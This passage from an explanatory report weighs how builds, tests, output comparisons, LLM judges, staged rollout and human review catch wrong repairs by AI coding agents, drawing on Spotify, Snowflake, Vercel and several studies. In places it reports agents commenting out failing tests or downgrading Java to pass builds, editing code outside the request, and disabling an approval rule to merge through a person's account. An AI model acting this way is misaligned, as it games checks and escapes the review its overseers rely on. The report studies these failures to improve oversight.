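| Build and type check | The source code and the new library's interface | Missing functions and mismatched types | Wrong values of the right type |
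| Existing tests | The program, with inputs and the results someone expects | Wrong results in the tested cases | Untested cases and outdated expectations |
| Output comparison | The same data, run through the old and new versions | Any difference on that data | Old mistakes and cases missing from the data |
| Review by a second model | The code change and the original request | Edits nobody asked for and some logical errors | Errors in the request and facts found in neither |
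| Limited release | A small share of real use | Crashes, delays and changes in user behavior | Rare faults and wrong results that affect no measured figure |
| Automatic rollback | An alarm and the previous version | Nothing beyond the alarm | Damage done before the alarm |

Data contracts and monitoring of incoming data, described earlier, check what arrives from upstream rather than the repair itself.

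### Builds and type checks

A build needs only the source code and the installed libraries, so it can run after every edit. A compiler would reject a call to `get_table` after the library's maintainers renamed the function. But it would accept a program that adds up `card_amount` and omits the voucher column, because both columns hold decimal numbers.

According to slides from KTH, a university in Stockholm, 43% of the 571 broken Java upgrades in BUMP failed to compile, 33% failed a test, and 21% broke a rule about which dependencies the project may use. BUMP, compiled by Reyes and colleagues, includes only upgrades that broke the build, so these shares leave out failures that the build didn't detect.

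An agent can also pass a build without repairing anything. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, early agents at the company commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java. A build that uses its own copy of the tests and settings would prevent both.

Companies can add their own rules at this stage. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes using a linter, a program that scans code for discouraged patterns, to flag code that would run but doesn't suit the company's systems. The agent then corrects the code immediately.

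### How many dependency faults tests detect

Update bots rely on a project's tests to show whether a new library version is safe. Before coding agents were common, *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2022) measured how far that reliance was justified. The study started with 521 Java projects that had tests and a quality badge, such as one for CI, and recorded which library calls the tests executed.

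For 262 of the projects, they then created 1,122,420 artificial updates, each with a small fault in a library function. A typical fault replaces one comparison with another:

```
if (daysLate > 30)     // original
if (daysLate >= 30)    // with the fault
```

They ran the tests on each faulty version. They also ran Uppdatera, a tool they had built. It lists the functions that differ between two versions of a library and looks for a chain of calls from the project to any of those functions.

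| | Direct dependencies | Indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls the tests executed, median project | 58% | 21% |
| Faults the tests detected, average | 47% | 35% |
| Faults Uppdatera flagged, average | 74% | 64% |

The detection rates overstate how many faults the tests would catch, because the researchers put faults only in functions that the tests already executed, and a test can't catch a fault in a function it never runs. The average project's tests executed 55% of its direct library calls, so they would catch roughly 0.55 × 0.47 ≈ 26% of such faults across all direct calls. For indirect dependencies, the same calculation gives about 9%. Both figures are rough because the coverage and detection rates come from different sets of projects.

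Detection rates also varied widely between projects. In a quarter of them, the tests detected at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies. A team with tests that good has much more reason to trust a passing result.

The design of the experiment partly explains Uppdatera's higher scores. Uppdatera flags every change the project can reach, including harmless refactoring of the library, and every artificial update contained a real fault. In 22 real updates, it found three unsafe ones that the tests had missed, along with three updates to libraries the projects didn't use. But it was more prone to false alarms than the tests. A tool like this is better at showing a reviewer where to look than at deciding whether to merge.

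### Tests that pass but no longer check anything

Even good tests become outdated as the code around them changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep them up to date. Its benchmark, TEBench, uses 314 code changes from ten open-source Java projects. The agent receives the new code with the old tests and has to find and change the tests that need updating. The researchers compare its choices with those of the project's developers.

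One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading web pages, whose developers had changed how it indents its output. Three tests failed because they expected the old layout. A fourth, called `unwrap`, removed all line breaks before comparing the text, so it passed with either layout. The developers rewrote `unwrap` to check the layout too. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired the three failing tests, but none changed `unwrap`.

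The full results show the same pattern. These are averages over seven configurations, where recall is the share of the developers' test changes that the agent also identified, and precision is the share of the agent's changes that matched the developers':

| Type of test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking: fails after the code change | 68% | 53% |
| Missing: nobody has tested the new behavior yet | 45% | 64% |
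| Stale: passes but no longer properly checks the behavior | 42% | 31% |

The configurations used Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in two harnesses), GPT-5.3-Codex, Qwen3.5, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their overall F1 scores ranged only from 45.7% to 49.4%.

Shang and colleagues attribute the weak results on stale tests to agents running the tests, fixing whatever fails and stopping when everything passes. Stale tests never fail, so this process doesn't flag them. In the jsoup task, Codex discovered two of the three broken tests only when it ran the full set, because they were in a different part of the project.

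The instructions warned the agents that passing tests were not enough, and suggested measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. But coverage would not have exposed `unwrap`, because a test can run the new code and then discard the part of the result that changed.

Finding stale tests was harder than fixing them. On tasks with only stale tests, the agents' edits scored 78 out of 100, not far below the 84 for tasks with only broken tests. A simple program that listed every test directly calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent. It also produced over 39,000 false alarms across the benchmark, so someone would have to narrow down the list.

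The benchmark counts only the developers' choices as correct, which probably makes the agents look worse than they were. When the developers had changed a single test method, the agents changed 3.6 on average, and some of the extra edits may have been useful. All the models tested also now have newer versions.

### When the same agent writes the repair and the test

An agent can add tests of its own, but these share its misunderstandings. Suppose an agent again mistakes `card_amount` for the old `amount`, runs its repair on the four orders and writes this test:

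```
def test_total_sales():
    assert total_sales(four_orders) == 440
```

The test passes because the agent copied 440 from the output of the program it was testing. If the agent had calculated the expected total separately by adding up the card payments, the test could have caught a mistake in the code, such as skipping a shop. It still could not have caught the misreading of the column, because both the code and the test would depend on that misreading.

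The test could also lead a later agent to reject the correct total of 480.

In the jsoup task, Codex wrote a new test that failed, then corrected the test and ran it again. This was reasonable because the task specified that the code was right and the tests were out of date. If an agent had instead repaired the code incorrectly, changing the test to fit the code would make the fault look like the intended behavior.

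The expected value needs to come from somewhere else, such as a bank statement, a worked example from the publisher, or a test that someone wrote before the repair. A second model could write the test, but it may misread the column name in the same way.

### Comparing outputs before and after

A team without good tests can run the old and new versions of the program on the same data and compare the results. This can reveal faults that nobody predicted or wrote a test for. For example, if a new version of the join library drops the order from shop 12, the comparison shows a total of 480 dollars before the upgrade and 420 after it.

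Comparing old and new output works best for repairs that should leave every result the same. If the upstream change is supposed to alter results, the comparison flags the intended differences along with the faults. In the Gremlin upgrade, a check that required identical output would have rejected the developers' repair and accepted an agent's wrapper that restored the wrong number.

As with the voucher queries, matching results are weak evidence that the new program is correct if the data lack the cases where it differs from the old one, or if the old program was already wrong.

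A library upgrade is easy to test this way because the old version is usually still available. After a change to a data source, the team needs the same records in both formats. It can get them only if the publisher supplies both formats for a while, or if someone saved the old data and can download the same records in the new format.

### Spotify's verifiers and its judge

Spotify combined several of these checks in Honk. In a post from December 2025, Spotify describes three ways that an automated change can fail:

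1. The agent produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, and at worst an engineer makes the change by hand.
2. The pull request fails in CI. An engineer then has to decide whether to rescue half-finished work.
3. The pull request passes CI but does the wrong thing. Spotify considers this the most serious failure, because such faults are hard to spot in changes across thousands of components.

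Spotify wrote verifiers, small programs that format, build and test code, to catch broken code before an engineer sees it. Each one activates based on what is in the repository, so a `pom.xml` file, for example, activates the Maven verifier. The agent can start verification at any time, but it has no information about which verifiers will run or how they work. The verifiers return a short confirmation or the most relevant error messages, so the agent doesn't have to read pages of build output. All relevant verifiers run again before Honk opens a pull request, and if any of them fails, Honk can't open it.

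These verifiers can't detect a change that builds, passes the tests and is still wrong, and Spotify's data repositories seldom had tests. Spotify had also found that some agents rewrote code nobody had asked them to touch or turned off unreliable tests. The company therefore added a judge, a language model that ran after the verifiers and checked whether the proposed change matched the original request.

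Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of the changes and the agent corrected about half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with a change the judge would not accept. Spotify had not yet tested the judge on changes known to be right or wrong, so these figures don't show how many rejections were justified.

Spotify later removed the judge. InfoQ reports that the engineers found it too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and that instructions to verify the work were enough as models improved. Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, confirms the removal in Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company and says the models and the harness had become good enough without it. Neither account gives the number of wrong changes that got through before or after the removal.

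Gustavsson also recalls that the judge raised the success rate of pull requests from 20–30% to about 80% in Honk's early days. The rejection rate from December 2025 is too low to explain that increase. Suppose 30 of 100 changes are correct and the judge rejects 25 of the 70 wrong ones. If the agent fixes half of the rejected changes and drops the rest, 42.5 of the remaining 87.5 changes are correct, which is about 49%. The early judge probably rejected a much larger share, or other improvements contributed.

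A judge of this kind is good at catching edits outside the request, but it can't detect faults that only outside information would reveal. If the request is to adapt the sales program to the new columns, replacing `amount` with `card_amount` fits the request even if `card_amount` is the wrong column. Detecting that error requires the meaning of the columns, which is in neither the request nor the code change.

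### Limited release and automatic rollback

A team can also release a change to a few users first and watch for problems. ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things* describes how Spotify gives new versions of its app to groups of testers and then to 1% of its users. If a severe problem appears, Spotify pauses the release.

Launched experiments can reveal harm that no earlier check measures. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to secondary measures, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions. Those were product experiments rather than repairs by agents, so the figure is not an error rate for agents.

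One percent of Spotify's users is nearly seven million people, but a smaller service may not see a rare fault at all. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the limited release handles 5,000 requests. The chance that the fault occurs even once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

A single failed request would probably not trigger an alarm either. The shop chain's nightly report is an even worse fit, because it has no stream of users to split between versions. The team could try the new version on a few shops first, but a total that was 40 dollars too low would not cause a crash or a complaint.

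Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measured figure, such as the error rate, passes a set limit. This reduces the damage from faults that push the figure past that limit, but not from other faults. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as the number of merged changes grew.

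Rollback works well after a library upgrade, since the team can reinstall the old version. After a schema change it may not work, because the old program queries a column that no longer exists. Rolling back the faulty voucher repair would replace a wrong total with a visible crash, but it would not correct the totals the program had already stored.

### Wrong repairs among those that pass

The share of wrong repairs among those that pass depends on the agent as well as the checks. Take an invented set of 100 repairs, of which 60 are right. That is slightly better than the best result on DEPBENCH, 56.7%. Suppose the checks pass 95% of the right repairs and 30% of the wrong ones:

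```
right repairs that pass:  60 × 0.95 = 57
wrong repairs that pass:  40 × 0.30 = 12
wrong share of passes:    12 / (57 + 12) = 17%
```

The checks stopped 28 of the 40 wrong repairs, but 12 of the 69 repairs that passed were still wrong, or about one in six. If the checks had stopped only half of the wrong repairs, 20 of the 77 that passed would have been wrong, or 26%. If the checks had detected none of the faults, all 40 wrong repairs would have passed, and 41% of the repairs that passed would have been wrong.

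A better agent lowers the share considerably even if the checks stay the same:

| Right repairs out of 100 | Wrong share if checks pass 30% of wrong repairs | Wrong share if checks pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 26% |
| 80 | 7% | 12% |
| 90 | 3% | 6% |
| 95 | 2% | 3% |

A better coding agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch than a weaker agent's, because the better agent is likely to fix the errors that builds and tests reveal and leave the ones they miss.

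A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose it has the same pass rates as the first. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it passes 3.6 of the 12 remaining wrong repairs and about 54 of the right ones, which lowers the wrong share to 6%. If it misses the same faults, all 12 pass again and the wrong share rises slightly, to 18%, because the second check also rejects a few right repairs. Two sets of tests from the same agent overlap more in the faults they miss than a set of tests and a comparison with bank records do.

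Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without a person involved, but little of that record is evidence about coding agents. The system predates them and worked best for simple changes made by fixed scripts. InfoQ reported in March 2026 that Honk was reaching 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, and a full year at that pace would account for only about 1.5% of the total. Gustavsson adds that Spotify had to build much better tests before it could merge changes automatically, because the teams that owned the code would no longer see every change.

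Merging a repair without review is therefore reasonable when the checks cover the likely faults and a mistake is easy to undo. A fix for a renamed function in a compiled language would often qualify if the project's tests exercise that function. Repairs that involve a new column mapping or a changed definition still need review, because a wrong one can pass every check before release. A team unsure about its library upgrades can insert small faults into its dependencies, as Hejderup and Gousios did, and count how many its checks miss.

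## What human review and monitoring still do

Some wrong repairs pass every automated check. In the earlier invented example, about one in six of the repairs that passed were wrong. People have to catch these, and they still have four tasks: deciding what a changed field should now mean, approving repairs, watching the program in live use, and taking responsibility for the result. Agents cannot yet reliably decide what a changed field should mean, and they can watch only what someone has set up monitoring for. People remain in charge of approval and responsible for the result largely because of policy.

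### Which tasks agents cannot yet do

Deciding what a field should mean takes knowledge that is often missing from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a small experiment on AI code review, tested how much that missing knowledge matters. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. On bugs that required unstated knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one function that calculated an intermediate rate by the wrong method, Claude commented on sorting in all five runs and declared the code correct. Each test used only five functions, so the percentages are rough.

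Better models may close this gap, but some of these decisions also need someone with the authority to make them. Whether users in a grace period count as paid members depends on what the company wants to measure. Spotify's engineers had their agent leave such fields to the teams that owned the pipelines.

Some companies already let software approve code changes, but AI reviewers make mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, including 16 whose defects it had named in its reviews. It may have treated the faulty behavior as outside the request. A person who read the comments as well as the verdict could have caught some of these patches.

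An agent that watches for alerts can miss a failure that doesn't trigger one. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* describes media files that Spotify's systems could not process. Sometimes the failure triggered no alert, and its effect on publishing went unnoticed for hours. Spotify has since added monitoring of the whole process. An agent could respond to the new alerts, but someone first had to decide what to monitor.

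Responsibility stays with people because a company can't hold a model to account. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect says that each software component belongs to a team that is fully responsible for it, even though most automated changes merge without the team seeing them.

Approval records may not show who made a decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 merges at a financial technology startup that required approval from someone other than the code's author. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the startup's technical lead, and GitHub recorded it as Manji's own. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. The account also had permission to change the approval rule, and agents had earlier turned the rule off to merge changes. Manji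 recommends giving agents separate accounts and counting only approvals from people.

A named approver may still not understand the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal is for AI companies, but a data team could similarly ask whoever approved a repair what the new column contains.

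### How Snowflake and Spotify divide the work

Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that repairs pipelines for the company's own data team. When monitoring detects a failure, the agent reads the logs and code, looks for the cause, tests a fix and opens a pull request. In the published example, an engineer chooses which repositories the agent may use and limits it to 50 turns and 30 minutes.

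The agent investigates nearly every monitored failure and takes under 16 minutes on average from detection to pull request. A person decides which pull requests to merge, and the team merged hundreds of them over five months.

Snowflake does not report how many fixes the reviewers rejected or how many merged fixes were wrong. The agent saves work in diagnosis and drafting, but without those numbers nobody outside the company can tell how much depends on the reviewers. The 16 minutes exclude the wait for a reviewer. Snowflake also has a commercial interest, since it plans to offer customers similar tools.

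Spotify merges most fleet-wide changes (edits across many of its repositories) without human review once they pass the checks. For many Java services, it keeps a shared list of library versions and tests the libraries against each other whenever someone proposes a change to the list. This lets it upgrade many libraries together.

Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that when the company added a coding agent to this system, the agent replaced only the scripts that edited the code. The steps for selecting repositories, reviewing changes and merging them stayed the same. Spotify doesn't report what share of the agent's changes merge without review. In March 2026, InfoQ reported that Spotify's engineers considered review the new bottleneck. They allowed the person running a migration to approve its pull requests, but automatic merging of documentation changes was still only a possibility, so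 people were probably still reviewing many of the agent's changes.

| | Snowflake's data team | Spotify's fleet-wide changes |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A monitored pipeline failure | A planned upgrade or migration |
| Who decides to merge | A person | Usually software, after checks |
| Main protection | The reviewer's judgment | Tests, monitoring and rollback |
| Figure not reported | Wrong or rejected fixes | Wrong changes that merged |

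Human review suits pipeline failures because their causes vary, so the reviewer has something new to judge each time. A fleet-wide upgrade may repeat nearly the same edit in a thousand repositories, and few people would read the last one as carefully as the first. Tests suit that work better, and money spent improving them helps with every later upgrade.

### An upgrade that failed in production

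In 2026, an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify passed the company's checks and was merged automatically, but it failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether a script or an AI agent made the upgrade, so the case is evidence about the checks rather than about coding agents. Singer also does not name the library or report how many users were affected or how long the problem lasted.

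Spotify is responding by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes during the owning team's working hours. The new schedule doesn't restore review before merging, but people who know the service will be at work if an upgrade fails.

Requiring approval might not have prevented the failure. A dependency upgrade often changes only a version number, so the pull request contains little for a reviewer to judge. The reviewer would have to study the library's changes or run the service under realistic conditions to find the fault. A trial on a few services, with someone monitoring them, would probably have been more useful than requiring approval for every pull request.

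### Would reverts reveal silent faults?

Even where companies still require review, there can be more changes than reviewers have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

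The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or problems that make code harder to maintain.

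Reverts are especially poor at revealing silent faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices the wrong result, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of writing a new fix. Suppose 1,000 merged changes include 20 with visible faults, which the team reverts, and 10 with silent faults, which nobody notices. If the silent faults triple to 30, the team still reverts 2% of the changes.

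The researchers also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change. They found no increase in bug fixes relative to new features. But a wrong revenue figure that turns up a quarter later would fall outside both periods, and a different developer might fix it.

The results may also be weak evidence about older code. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated increase in output from adopting AI was about 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Most of the measured increase came from newer repositories, where there may be less old code to maintain.

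### How well reviewers catch errors

There is little direct evidence on how often people catch mistakes in agent-written changes, and even less on repairs after an upstream change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the most relevant experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labeling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If the same holds for whole pull requests, review is weakest on the large migrations where agents also struggle.

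*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) had developers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The code author's stated seniority affected their ratings, but disclosing AI use did not. An agent that uses a technical lead's account might therefore get a different review from one that uses a junior engineer's.

Developers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

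Data from actual reviews provide some support for this. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. This extra attention doesn't help with changes that nobody has time to read, however, and developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the added work can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

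*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. People took part in reviewing about 16%. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low overall rate doesn't show that reviewers neglect agents' work. Approvals without a comment also count as no review in these data, so some people may have read the code without being counted as reviewers.

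Even a careful human reviewer can't tell from the code change alone what happened upstream, and neither could Spotify's former AI judge. The engineers at Manji's company reported that review was most useful when they checked a change against something outside it. The shop chain, for example, could compare one day's total with the payment company's statement.

### Where to spend attention

Some companies already reserve human review for riskier changes. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels each pull request as low or high risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review, while changes to areas such as payments, security and data integrity need human approval.

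During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and the team reverted none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed, a difference that could be due to chance. One change caused an incident after the model had labeled it high risk and a person had approved it. Vercel has an interest in promoting its agent, and, as in the study by He and colleagues, counting reverts can miss silent faults.

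The model also rates risk from the code change, its title and its description, and labels the change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This could fail for data repairs, because replacing one column name with another is a tiny edit even if 50 reports depend on it.

A better rule for maintenance would consider three things: how visible a wrong repair would be, how far its effects would spread, and how easily the team could undo them. These can go into a rough estimate:

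expected harm = p × (d × h + u)

Here p is the chance that the repair is wrong, d is the number of days before someone notices, h is the harm per day, and u is the work needed to undo it. A less visible fault raises d, a wider spread raises h, and a repair that is harder to reverse raises u. With invented values for the shop chain, measuring harm in hours of wasted work, the results are:

| Change | p | d | h | u | Expected harm |
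|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch release of the download library | 2% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 hours |
| Renamed column | 10% | 30 | 1 | 10 | 4 hours |
| Changed definition | 30% | 90 | 2 | 40 | 66 hours |

If a review takes half an hour and catches half of the wrong repairs, it would save about two minutes on the patch release, two hours on the renamed column and 33 hours on the changed definition, so only the last two are worth reviewing.

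The patch release can merge automatically if the tests cover the download and the team can reinstall the old version. It should go out during working hours, so that someone can respond if it fails. If the tests don't cover the library's behavior, a person should review the upgrade, because a fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

The calculation also changes if a company installs the same patch in 1,000 services at once. With the same values for each service, the expected harm is 60 hours, but reviewing every pull request would take 500 hours. Trying the patch on a few services first is a better use of time.

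The renamed column causes a visible failure, but a wrong repair may go unnoticed. A person should confirm that `gross_amount` contains what `amount` used to contain, either by checking the publisher's notice or by comparing the same orders in both formats. The agent can then update every query, and automated comparisons can check the results. The reviewer doesn't need to read each edit, but the team should keep the raw data so it can recalculate the totals if the mapping turns out to be wrong.

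When the payment company stops including sales tax, the agent can find the affected reports and prepare one version that reports 480 dollars and another that reports 400. Before the agent applies either version, the person responsible for the sales report should choose one, record the reason and tell the people who use the figures. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that people step in when the stakes are high or the agent's reasoning is uncertain. Uncertainty is a poor trigger for review here, because an agent that hasn't found the notice about sales tax may be confident in the wrong total.
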